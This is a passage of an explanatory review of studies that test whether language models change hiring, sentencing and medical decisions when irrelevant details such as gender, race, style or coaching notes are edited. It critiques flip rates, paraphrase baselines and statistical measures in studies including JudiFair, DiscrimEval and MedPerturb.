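The "spurious" flips are more informative. In about 28 pairs, the model gave equivalent reasons for different decisions, so those reasons can't explain the difference. Spurious flips made up 24% of all flips after authority swaps, 19% after framing swaps and 13% after demographic swaps. Each group had so few flips that this ranking may be due to chance.

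### Grading call-centre staff

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at the call-centre software company Observe.AI ran a larger and more realistic test, on workplace evaluation. They gave 18 models 3,000 transcripts of real customer calls averaging about 20 minutes. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had resolved the customer's issue, and wrote coaching notes for the agent. Employers use such evaluations when deciding pay and promotions.

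The researchers changed the agent's apparent identity, the background information attached to the call, or the agent's style of speaking. Some identity edits changed only a name. Others added phrases, such as "Inshallah" for a Muslim agent. These are the average flip rates across the 18 models:

| What the researchers changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Ethnicity, by name only | 6.0% |
| Religion, by name only | 6.3% |
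| Gender, by name and pronouns | 6.8% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
| The agent's past scores | 9.0% |
| Religion, by name and phrases | 9.2% |
| The customer's status | 9.6% |
| Ethnicity, by name and phrases | 9.7% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest average flip rate, 5.4%, and Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B had the highest, 13.0%. Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones from the same company, but accuracy was a poor predictor of consistency. Four models that agreed with human graders on 79% to 83% of the original calls had flip rates from 6.3% to 10.9%.

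To estimate how much of this was randomness, the researchers also ran the unchanged transcripts repeatedly. For most models, randomness alone did not explain the changes seen after edits. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its answer in 1.3% of reruns, compared with 5.4% of edited calls. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its answer on a rerun but did so on 10.6% of the edited pairs. DeepSeek-R1, however, changed its answer in 9.0% of reruns, which accounts for most of its 10.9% rate on edits.

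Mayilvaghanan and colleagues take this as evidence of unfairness. But reruns don't measure how often a model changes its answer after any small edit, and their style results suggest that many such edits would change verdicts. Making an agent slightly more formal, for example by replacing "Sorry about that" with "I apologize for the inconvenience", changed about as many verdicts as changing the agent's gender, and more than changing the ethnicity suggested by the name. The comparison is imperfect because a style change usually rewrites more of the transcript than a name change.

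Some of the edits may also be relevant to the questions. Twenty of the 30 questions are subjective, and one includes an instruction to mark an agent down for sounding "robotic, scripted, or overly formal". A model that changes its answer to that question when the agent becomes more formal may be following instructions. Knowing that a customer has threatened to cancel could help a grader judge whether the customer left the call satisfied. And "Inshallah, your issue should be resolved soon" may sound less definite than the same promise without "Inshallah". Claude 4 Sonnet screened the edited transcripts for changes of meaning and rejected 16% of those with ethnic phrases and 20% of those with religious ones. People who checked the remainder agreed with it in about 98% of cases. However, Claude 4 Sonnet was also the most consistent model in the study, so the model with the best result had helped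 select the transcripts used in the test.

The coaching notes had the largest effect, which is difficult to defend because a note that the agent "needs more empathy" describes earlier calls, and the model is supposed to judge the present one. Changing such notes moved the score attached to the model's suggestions for improvement by an average of 25.6 points out of 100, compared with 14.9 for past performance scores and 3.5 for gender. An employee with a poor record could therefore get poor marks partly because of that record, and the new marks would then be added to it.

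To reduce the inconsistency, the researchers added fairness instructions to the prompts of eight models. Seven became more consistent, with flip rates falling by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose by 0.3. Claude 4 Sonnet's fell by 2.5 points, or nearly half. In most models, most of the inconsistency remained.

### DiscrimEval, with and without a baseline

Neither of these studies shows which group benefits, but an older test does. DiscrimEval is a set of yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs and dating. Tamkin and colleagues published it in 2023 and reported discrimination when they ran it on Anthropic's Claude 2.0.

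Yang and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used the 70 scenarios that state the person's demographics outright and compared 14 alternative profiles with a white man aged 60. For each comparison, they measured the change in the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Describing the person as Black raised the larger model's log-odds by 1.00 on average. That increase would raise a 50% chance of approval to 73%, or a 90% chance to 96%. Describing the person as a woman raised the log-odds by 0.33, and giving the person's age as 100 lowered them by 0.72. The pattern resembled the one in Claude 2.0.

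They then applied their paraphrase comparison to these shifts. None of the 14 profiles differed significantly from its paraphrases on either model. Because they made 14 comparisons, they required a probability below about 0.0036 that a difference so large would arise by chance. The lowest probability was 0.007, for a 20-year-old on the larger model, and the probability for a Black person on the same model was 0.032.

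This seriously weakens the case for treating the raw shifts as proof of discrimination. It doesn't prove fairness either, because the tests measured how far the answers moved and ignored the direction. Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half, while the word "Black" raises them by 1 in every scenario. The changes are about the same size, but only the second pattern favours anyone. With 70 scenarios, the tests could also have missed modest effects. They did not include Claude 2.0, so the original finding about that model still stands.

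Yang and colleagues did test for a directional bias in another experiment, where they had a direction in mind beforehand. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The model usually gave its answer such a high probability that this shift rarely changed the answer, and the gender swap produced only 0.7 percentage points more flips than paraphrasing did. A real bias in one direction can therefore have almost no effect on the flip rate.

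### Comparing the wording of answers

Some researchers look for bias in models' written answers, where there is no verdict to change. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing framework named CAFFE. It takes stereotypes from an existing dataset, generates pairs of prompts that differ in the group they mention, and counts a failure when the model's two answers are not similar enough. On 10,858 pairs, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the time, Mistral 7B 89% and Llama 2 7B 93%.

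These rates depend heavily on how the software measures similarity. With another common measure, GPT-4o mini's failure rate never exceeded 6.3%. The researchers chose the measure that flagged the most failures because they considered it the most sensitive. But they had no independent way to tell real failures from false alarms, and they didn't rerun or paraphrase questions to see how much answers to the same question vary. Many of the paired questions also call for different answers. One pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and then of straight men, and a good answer to the first question might discuss stigma that isn't relevant to the second. A 75% failure rate on such questions doesn't imply that the model would treat gay and straight job applicants differently.

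In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice on behalf of people who differed in age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used more cautious words, such as "might" and "could", when advising younger men. It is unclear whether this harms them, because cautious advice is sometimes better.

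### Why studies disagree about who benefits

The studies that report which group is favoured disagree. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, human employers favoured White names. In the raw DiscrimEval results, decisions favoured Black people and women, and Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that models favoured Black and female candidates when hiring prompts included realistic details. But the professor-and-nurse experiment found the traditional association of men with the higher-status job.

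The difference between the tasks probably explains part of this. When asked for a person's profession, a model can use whatever statistical associations it has learned, including the fact that most nurses are women. When asked whether someone should get a loan, it makes a recommendation, and developers train models not to discriminate in recommendations. That training could overcorrect, so a model might link women with nursing and still tend to favour a woman when deciding whom to interview. The two results would then be compatible, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

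Results also depend on how a test signals race. DiscrimEval's explicit scenarios state that a person is Black, which makes race conspicuous and may prompt the model to be careful. A name on a résumé is a less conspicuous signal, and it also suggests age and class. Results vary between models too, even within one family. The word "Black" raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.25 on the smaller Llama and by four times as much on the larger one.

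Researchers can miss a preference or detect it depending on which outcome they count. Suppose a model slightly favors women when scoring applicants, and an employer interviews everyone who scores above 50. If nearly all applicants score 80 or more, the preference changes no verdicts. If the employer raises the cutoff to 85 and many applicants score close to it, the same preference could decide who gets an interview.

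## Do irrelevant facts change AI judgments in legal cases?

Details such as the defendant's savings or the judge's religion change some of the prison terms that language models give in criminal cases. Where the law gives a clear answer, some newer models have ignored such details more reliably than human judges did. People disagree about whether that makes the models better judges.

### Sentencing with one fact changed

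In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built the JudiFair test from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They picked 65 facts, which they call labels, that should not affect a sentence. Some describe the people involved, including the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. Others concern the time and place of the crime or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 possible values in total, so writing each judgment once with each value gives 177,100 versions. The researchers told each model to act as a judge who knows Chinese law and to return only the sentence.

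The researchers left out cases in which the law makes a label relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case, but the relevance of some remaining labels is still debatable. Two of these often changed the sentence: the level of the court, and whether the authorities had detained or otherwise restricted the defendant before trial. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a high court may lead a model to treat the crime as serious. A financial analyst's prestige raised a similar difficulty, although here the file already contains the facts of the crime.

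### Three measures of unfairness

Suppose a model sentences four thieves, once with each defendant described as a man and once as a woman. The table gives the model's sentences and those the court imposed, in months.

| Case | Male defendant | Female defendant | Actual sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| C | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 66 | 60 |

The first measure, inconsistency, is a flip rate. The sentence changed in two of the four cases, so the inconsistency for this label is 50%. A change of one month counts as much as a change of ten years. To get a figure for the whole model, Hu and colleagues average over the labels:

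$$\text{Inconsistency}=\frac{\sum_{l} w_l\,p_l}{\sum_{l} w_l}$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of judgments in which the sentence changes with label $l$, and $w_l$ is the number of usable judgments for that label.

The second measure, bias, asks whether the changes favour one value of the label. For each label, the researchers fit a regression:

$$\ln(\text{sentence}_{iv}+1)=\gamma+\alpha_v+\beta_i+\varepsilon_{iv}$$

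The term $\beta_i$ is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each judgment $i$. It absorbs everything that stays the same across the versions of a case, such as the seriousness of the crime. The term $\alpha_v$ then measures the average effect of giving the label the value $v$ instead of a reference value. The logarithm puts this effect in percentage terms, so a few very long sentences don't dominate the result.

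When the fact has only two values, $\alpha_v$ is the average difference within the pairs. In the example it is 0.077, so women get sentences about 8% longer. Like the net difference in the loan example, $\alpha_v$ would be zero if changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

JudiFair involves 96 such comparisons per model, because each label has one reference value and the 65 labels have 161 values in all. If a comparison counts as significant whenever chance would produce so large an effect less than 10% of the time, about ten will pass by luck alone. Hu and colleagues therefore calculate how likely chance would be to produce at least the number they found, $k$:

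$$p=\sum_{m=k}^{96}\binom{96}{m}\,0.1^{m}\,0.9^{96-m}$$

The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares the size of the model's errors between groups. In the example, the model misses the actual sentence by an average of 1.5 months for men and 4.5 months for women. A heavily biased model can still do well on this measure. In an illustration from Hu and colleagues, a model gives men 100 months and women 200 when the court gave both 150, so its error is 50 months for each group. The measure also treats the courts' sentences as correct, so a model can score well by reproducing the courts' prejudices.

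### What JudiFair found

The main experiment used 15 models at temperature 0, which makes their choice of words least random. Hu and colleagues give the average inconsistency as both over 15% and around 18%, so changing a label changed the sentence in roughly one case in six. They did not subtract the share of sentences that change when a model gets the identical file twice, so an unknown part of this is noise, which can occur even at temperature 0. They ran a sixteenth model, DeepSeek-V3, only at temperature 1.

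Fourteen of the 15 models had a greater number of statistically significant biases than chance would explain. In the researchers' detailed counts, an average of about 26 of the 65 labels significantly affected the sentences a model gave, while chance alone would produce fewer than ten such effects. Demographic labels had significant effects more often than other labels.

Most of these effects were a few per cent, and they don't form a simple pattern of prejudice. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave sentences about 5% shorter to penniless defendants than to those with a million in savings, and about 12% shorter to ethnic minorities than to Han Chinese defendants. Hu and colleagues write that models which responded to the defendant's sex generally treated women more leniently, as human courts often do, but the paper's coefficients are mixed. Zhipu AI's GLM-4 gave women sentences about 3% shorter,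 while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B each gave women sentences about 11% longer.

Another of Zhipu's models, GLM-4 Flash, gave sentences about 3% shorter for crimes committed in the afternoon than in the morning, and this difference was also significant. Prejudice is an unlikely explanation. The model's judgments may shift slightly with any change of wording, and more than a thousand judgments are enough to detect a small, regular shift. A paraphrase baseline, which is the amount of change that harmless rewording of about the same length causes, would have helped separate such shifts from bias against a group. The larger effect of demographic labels suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of any one effect comes from the group.

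The models were also poor at sentencing. They missed the actual sentence by an average of 65 months, and their average percentage error was 219%. A sentence can't be more than 100% too short, so many of theirs must have been far too long. Most of the models were small or medium-sized ones that answer without extended reasoning, and all came out before February 2025. Among them, newer models were no less biased than older ones.

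### Why noisier models can look less biased

Hu and colleagues found that more inconsistent models had fewer significant biases, a correlation that chance would produce about 1% of the time. This is probably because randomness makes a bias harder to detect. Bias alone would make a model more inconsistent, since a biased model has to change some sentences.

Suppose two models each lengthen poor defendants' sentences by 2% on average. In the first, the difference within a pair varies by about 10 percentage points from case to case. Over 1,100 cases, the average's uncertainty is about 0.3 points, so the 2% effect is clearly distinguishable from chance. In the second, the difference varies by 60 points and the average's uncertainty is 1.8 points, so the same 2% effect could easily be chance. The second model changes more sentences by larger amounts, yet a researcher who counts statistically significant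 results will find no bias in it.

The same models showed a similar pattern when the temperature was raised to 1. Their sentences became less consistent, and the average number of labels with significant effects fell from about 26 to 20. For Microsoft's Phi-4 it fell from 39 to 14, although the model's training had not changed. The number rose in a few models, including GLM-4. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may mask underlying biases or may reduce them. The first explanation fits these results better.

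Ranking models by flip rate or by number of significant biases could therefore mislead a court choosing between them. Flip rate favours a steady model, even if all its changes lengthen sentences for the same group, while the number of significant biases favours an erratic one. The court would learn more from the estimated size of each directional effect, with its margin of error.

Noise may also partly explain why the more accurate models in JudiFair had more significant biases. Hu and colleagues infer that models pick up the courts' prejudices as they learn to predict real sentences. That may be true, but a model whose sentences vary wildly will be inaccurate and its biases will be hard to detect, so the correlation would appear even if accurate and inaccurate models were equally biased.

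### Models and judges on the same cases

JudiFair uses real court sentences as a benchmark, but it can't show how a human judge would have reacted to the edited files. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) could compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with human judges because they gave it a case from an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated war crimes appeal, modelled on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

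The experiment varied whether the case materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which should not matter to the legal question, and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, which should matter a great deal. Combining these gives four versions of the appeal, which test whether the model reacts to an irrelevant change and whether it misses a relevant one.

GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges showed the reverse pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran also tried prompting the model to decide more like a human judge, but this didn't work. The judges' results are less certain than the model's because 31 judges are few for an experiment with four versions.

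Their follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a civil case in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is injured in an accident. The judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the claim. According to passages quoted by readers on Hacker News, each subject acts as a judge in either Wyoming or South Dakota and must apply that state's method for choosing between the two laws. One method is a rule, which fixes the answer once the facts are known, and the other is a standard, which requires the judge to weigh several considerations. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and how sympathetic the parties seemed.

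OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time overall, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The judges' rate is about what random guessing would achieve, since there were only two possible answers. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

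These scores depend on what counts as an error. Like the original study of the judges, Posner and Saran define an error as a departure from the law, but they acknowledge that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. On that reading, some of the judges' "errors" were legitimate decisions. The perfect scores also come from variations on a single accident, and an unchanged answer doesn't rule out that sympathy had an influence too weak to change it.

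### A virtue or a lack of judgment?

The case for the models' consistency is that people who have done the same thing should be treated the same. A defendant shouldn't go free because of a moving life story. People also can't plan around the law unless they can predict how courts will apply it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer, on average, to the judges' mean. The researchers treat that mean as a cautious stand-in for the correct sentence and conclude that models can be more accurate than judges. But the judges' sentences vary around the mean, so a model that consistently gives a sentence fairly near it will be rated more accurate than the average judge. The mean would also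 reflect any bias the judges share.

Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite view, in a passage that the US bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) quoted with some amusement. They argue that human judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral or social results is a strength, though it looks like a weakness. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students do, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o is a worse judge than professionals.

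The comparison with students is less convincing than the argument about departing from rules. Students may be worse judges because they lack experience with witnesses, evidence and courtroom procedure, but still apply precedent well. GPT-4o's resemblance to them in one experiment doesn't show that it shares their other weaknesses, or that the judges were wise to depart from precedent. The judges favoured a defendant whom the experimenters had made sympathetic, and whether that was mercy or favouritism depends on whether his personal qualities should have counted.

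In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested more directly whether models can balance a rule against the justice of a case. They ran six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the law when told to decide by justice. Humans weighed the two against each other.

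GPT-4o may therefore have disregarded sympathy in the war crimes experiment more because of the instruction it received than because of a stable tendency to follow precedent. Katz and Zamir made the models slightly less formalistic by asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, but the models remained much more rigid than people. For a court, the wording of the instruction would then be a major decision, because the same wording would apply to every case.

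Posner raised a further doubt in an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said that models write plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". In his view, models learn from published opinions, which give the official account of how judges decide and omit much of what actually influences them. The war crimes experiment partly answers this doubt for GPT-4o. Its decisions changed when the precedent changed, so precedent must have influenced them.

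### Where the models are less formal

Models look much less detached when the case is closer or the task leaves them more room. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented US criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer checked them. In one, a woman has killed her partner with a kitchen knife during a fight. Each model decided as twelve jurors of differing backgrounds and politics, both with and without an emotional courtroom statement from the defendant. These are the results for five of the models:

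| Model | Lighter verdict after the statement | Harsher verdict | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.9% | 16.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

In 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average. Wu points to research on human jurors, who sometimes take an emotional appeal as a sign of guilt. The simulated jurors were also harsher toward defendants with backgrounds opposite to their own and more lenient toward those who resembled them.

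Not all of these changes are failures. The woman says in her statement that her partner came at her with a bottle, which a juror ought to consider because it bears on self-defence. The models were also playing characters with assigned political views, so favouring a similar defendant may be accurate acting. GPT-5.5's nearly equal numbers of lighter and harsher verdicts could include a lot of noise, since Wu doesn't compare them with repeated runs on the same file. Unlike the appeal, Wu's cases were deliberately controversial, and only three of the 500 produced the same verdict from every juror and model. A small influence can change the decision when the evidence supports several verdicts.

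Models also have wide discretion when they set damages. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), five models set compensation for employees in a discrimination case. They awarded between 1.6 and 3.1 times as much when the employer was a prestigious firm as when it was an ordinary one, compared with a human benchmark of 3 times as much. An expert witness's university had much less effect on the models than on people.

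Liu ran each prompt only ten times, and the awards varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest ratio, with average awards of $74.5 million against the prestigious firm and $24.3 million against the ordinary one. Its highest award was $325 million. That award must have been against the prestigious firm, because the ten awards against the ordinary firm total only $243 million. Without it, the ratio falls from about 3.1 to 1.9. Prestige may also be partly relevant, because a court that wants to punish an employer may need a larger sum to affect a rich one.

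The models' strong response to precedent can also be a weakness. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions about European Union law together with reference texts altered to mislead them, for instance by changing the date on which a law took effect. The models could disregard anything that seemed misleading, but they still tended to trust false references that looked authoritative, and larger models did so more. Courts already receive filings with invented citations, so a model that follows any precedent it is given could be consistent and still reach the wrong result.

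## Do irrelevant details change AI medical recommendations?

Language models change some of their medical recommendations when someone rewrites a case without altering its clinical facts. The evidence that they react specifically to the patient's gender is much weaker. Researchers have argued over this using the same cases. The team that built the dataset compared models with people, and a later team compared gender edits with ordinary rewording.

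### Models against medical students

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) started from 200 cases. Half were cancer patients' questions and posts from a Reddit health forum, and half were exam-style or dermatology cases. The researchers left out conditions tied to sex, such as prostate cancer. A small Llama model rewrote each case in the first half in four separate ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of", and making the patient more expressive, with words such as "wow" and "really". For the second half, two GPT-4 agents playing doctor and patient turned the cases into conversations, which were then summarized. This made 800 versions in total.

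Four models (GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med) answered three yes-or-no questions about each version. The questions asked whether the patient could manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needed a test, a referral or some other resource. Thirty-six medical students, whom the researchers call clinicians, answered the same questions. Three students read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

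The students recommended managing at home about 37% more often than the models did. Gourabathina and colleagues also concluded that the gender and style edits influenced the models more than the students. That conclusion rests on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one:

$$\text{MI}=\sum_{a,b}p_{ab}\,\ln\frac{p_{ab}}{p_{a\cdot}\,p_{\cdot b}}$$

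Here $p_{ab}$ is the share of cases that get answer $a$ in the original version and $b$ in the edited one, while $p_{a\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot b}$ are the overall shares of each answer. The researchers read a higher value as greater stability. But the value also depends on how evenly the answers divide between yes and no, as an invented example with 100 cases shows:

| | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both | Flip rate | Mutual information |
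|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 10% | 0.37 |
| Model | 98 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.0001 |

The model changes its answer a fifth as often as the student but gets a far lower score, because it answers yes so often that there is almost no variation to predict. Real models' answers are lopsided in this way too. When Yang and colleagues later ran the original cases on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it recommended a test or other resource in 99% of them. The mutual information result therefore doesn't show that the models were less stable than the students.

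For the conversations and summaries, the researchers used a flip rate instead, and the students looked less stable, with about 20% more changes than the models. Some of this contrast may come from the change of measure, since a model that nearly always gives the same answer will look unstable on the first measure and stable on the second. But that can't explain all of it, because the students recommended self-management over 30% more often and resources about 20% less often when given the summaries. The summaries may have left out or played down something important.

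The expressive edits seem to have affected the students strongly too. On self-management for the cancer patients, the students' majority answer matched the models' in 38% of the original cases and 94% of the expressive ones. Apart from Palmyra-Med, the models almost never recommended self-management for these patients, so the students probably accounted for most of the change, going from recommending it in roughly 60% of cases to fewer than 10%. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people mostly ignored the style edits. The patients may have sounded sicker, which would make a more cautious recommendation reasonable.

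### The same cases with a paraphrase baseline

Yang and colleagues tested whether the edits changed the models' answers more than harmless rewording would. They reran the gender and style experiment on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using the 100 patient-written and cancer cases. GPT-5.2 wrote a paraphrase to match the length of each edit. In a post from a 28-year-old woman whose arms ache when she sneezes, swapping the gender changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase also changed one, from "somewhat" to "fairly".

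Matching the size of the edits matters because larger edits cause more flips. When the researchers increased the share of paraphrased tokens from 5% to 60%, the smaller model's flip rate on the self-management question rose from 6% to 14%. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless if it were compared with a paraphrase that rewrote half the case.

The researchers compared each of the four edits with its paraphrase on five measures, for three questions and two models. Three of the measures, including the flip rate and mutual information, used only the final answers. The other two measured how far the model's probabilities of yes and no had moved, even if the answer stayed the same. Because this made 120 tests, the researchers used a stricter significance threshold. Only five results were significant, all for the expressive edits on the smaller model. On the self-management question,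 those edits flipped the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did.

None of the gender tests reached statistical significance. Depending on the question and the model, the share of answers that flipped was between two percentage points lower and one point higher with gender edits than with paraphrases. The researchers found a similar result on medical exam questions, where swapping gender flipped 14.9% of one model's answers and paraphrasing flipped 14.1%.

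The method can detect a strong effect. When the researchers asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. Smaller effects are harder to detect. With only 100 cases, even a 6-point excess of flips on the question about visits was not significant. As in the DiscrimEval re-analysis, the tests also ignored the direction of the flips, so they could have missed a small but consistent bias toward one gender.

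Some of the paraphrases may have altered a case's meaning, which would raise the baseline and hide real effects. It was also hard to make paraphrases that changed as much text as the style edits, because the expressive versions changed a median of 53% of the tokens. In the sneezing case, the expressive version needed 222 token edits, and the closest paraphrase within the limit made 142. Every paraphrase that missed its target changed too little. This gave the edits an easier baseline to beat, which strengthens the negative results but slightly weakens the five positive ones.

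### Why repeated runs were not enough

Yang and colleagues also ran a simpler check of whether an edit changes more answers than chance does. For each case, they drew ten answers to the original and ten to the edited version, and measured how far apart the two sets were. They then shuffled the 20 answers into two random groups of ten and measured again, repeating this 10,000 times. If the edit made no difference, the first measurement should be similar to the shuffled ones.

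In 14 of the 24 comparisons, the change exceeded this sampling noise. These included every comparison for the hedging and expressive edits, and two for the gender swap on the larger model. But in 12 of the 14, the change did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any of the five measures. Testers who relied only on repeated runs would have reported a gender effect in two comparisons where rewording could explain the change.

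The researchers point out that the two checks use different statistics and that the paraphrase test is stricter in other ways. Some of the 12 may have failed for reasons unrelated to paraphrasing. A given change is also easier to detect in a model whose answers vary less between runs, as JudiFair suggested. On the self-management question, the gender swap moved the two models' answers by almost the same amount, but only the larger model's change was significant, because its answers varied less.

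The re-analysis included no people and neither of the other two models from the original experiment. It weakens the claim that these two Llama models react to gender, but it can't show whether models are more easily swayed than clinicians. A model that changes its answer after any rewording may still change its answers much more often than a doctor would.

### Race and pain treatment

The same team revisited Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases in which a patient needs treatment for pain. In 2021, its creators reported that GPT-2 Large, a small model by today's standards, was more likely to deny treatment to some groups, especially Asian men. They compared eight combinations of race and gender, and seven of the 28 possible pairs differed significantly. Yang and colleagues found significant differences in five pairs, and Asian men again fared worst. The largest gap involving Asian men was with Hispanic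 men, for whom the model's probability of denying treatment was 2.9 percentage points lower.

In four of the five pairs, paraphrasing one patient's case also had a significant effect. The researchers think this suggests that the apparent racial bias may largely be sensitivity to wording. The argument is incomplete, because two effects can both be significant and still differ in size or direction. The repeated result for Asian men is also inconclusive, since the same model was given the same cases and could have responded to the same incidental wording.

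The second experiment was a more direct test. It used regression to estimate how changing a white man to a Black or an Asian man affected the odds of treatment, on GPT-2 and two Qwen models from 2025. Compared with the paraphrases, neither change produced a significant disadvantage, but the experiment didn't test for an advantage. For Black patients on GPT-2, the estimate favoured treatment, and the reported p-value of 0.999 implies that a test for an advantage would have given about 0.001. When the baseline was instead an irrelevant sentence placed before the case, the estimate still favoured treatment, but it was much smaller and could easily have been chance.

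### Ten physicians and five models

Medical students are a weak substitute for doctors. In September 2026, MedPerturb's lead author and another team published *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark with practising physicians. It included 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases and used the same three questions and the same kinds of gender and tone edits. The tone edits were milder, adding at most one or two words per sentence. Ten physicians gave 7,356 annotations on about 2,450 of the scenarios. The models were GPT-4o, MedGemma 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, all well behind the leading models of late 2026.

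The correct answer for each case was the majority vote of three physicians who read the original version. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched these answers 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians matched them 90.5% of the time.

An edit might change what a case means clinically, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. The table shows the average change in accuracy on those cases across the four edits, in percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1 on the visit question, the paper's summary gives −12.5, but its detailed results and overall average both imply −22.5, so the table uses −22.5.

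| | Average | Manage at home | Visit | Tests or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians' +0.8 is much less impressive than it looks, because the comparison excluded cases in which their majority answer changed. If two of three physicians say that a patient should come in, "yes" becomes the correct answer. If two of the three who read the edited version then say "no", the researchers exclude the case. In every remaining case, most physicians gave the correct answer for both versions, so their accuracy could hardly fall. The researchers kept the cases in which a model changed its answer, so the models' accuracy could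 fall more easily.

The physicians' majority changed in between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the question, and those cases were discarded. After a gender swap, it changed in 23% of cases on the self-management question. This doesn't prove the physicians reacted to gender, because no physician read two versions of the same case. A new group of three might have voted differently even on the unedited text.

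How much of the change came from such disagreement is hard to determine. On the self-management question, individual physicians matched the majority 85.4% of the time, which implies a split vote in about 44% of the original cases. The paper also reports 91% agreement among physicians on the same question, which would imply fewer split votes. The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same annotations. A second group of physicians reading the unedited cases would have shown how often physicians' answers differ even when the case stays the same.

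The results are different when no cases are discarded. After the gender edits, the physicians' accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 points. Llama's also fell by 2.2, MedGemma's by 3.3 and GPT-4o's by 3.4, compared with 10.4 for Qwen and 15.0 for DeepSeek-R1. This comparison is biased in the other direction, because the physicians had set the correct answers for the original cases themselves, and any new group would probably score a little lower. Even so, only Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 were clearly less steady than the physicians after gender edits. GPT-4o differed more clearly from the physicians after the expressive edits, when its accuracy fell by 10 points and theirs by about 5 on the same two sources of cases.

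### What caused the models' errors?

The new benchmark has no paraphrase baseline. The researchers ran each model with three random seeds and took the majority answer, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't show how the model responds to harmless rewording. So we can't attribute a fall in accuracy to gender or tone rather than to the rewording itself.

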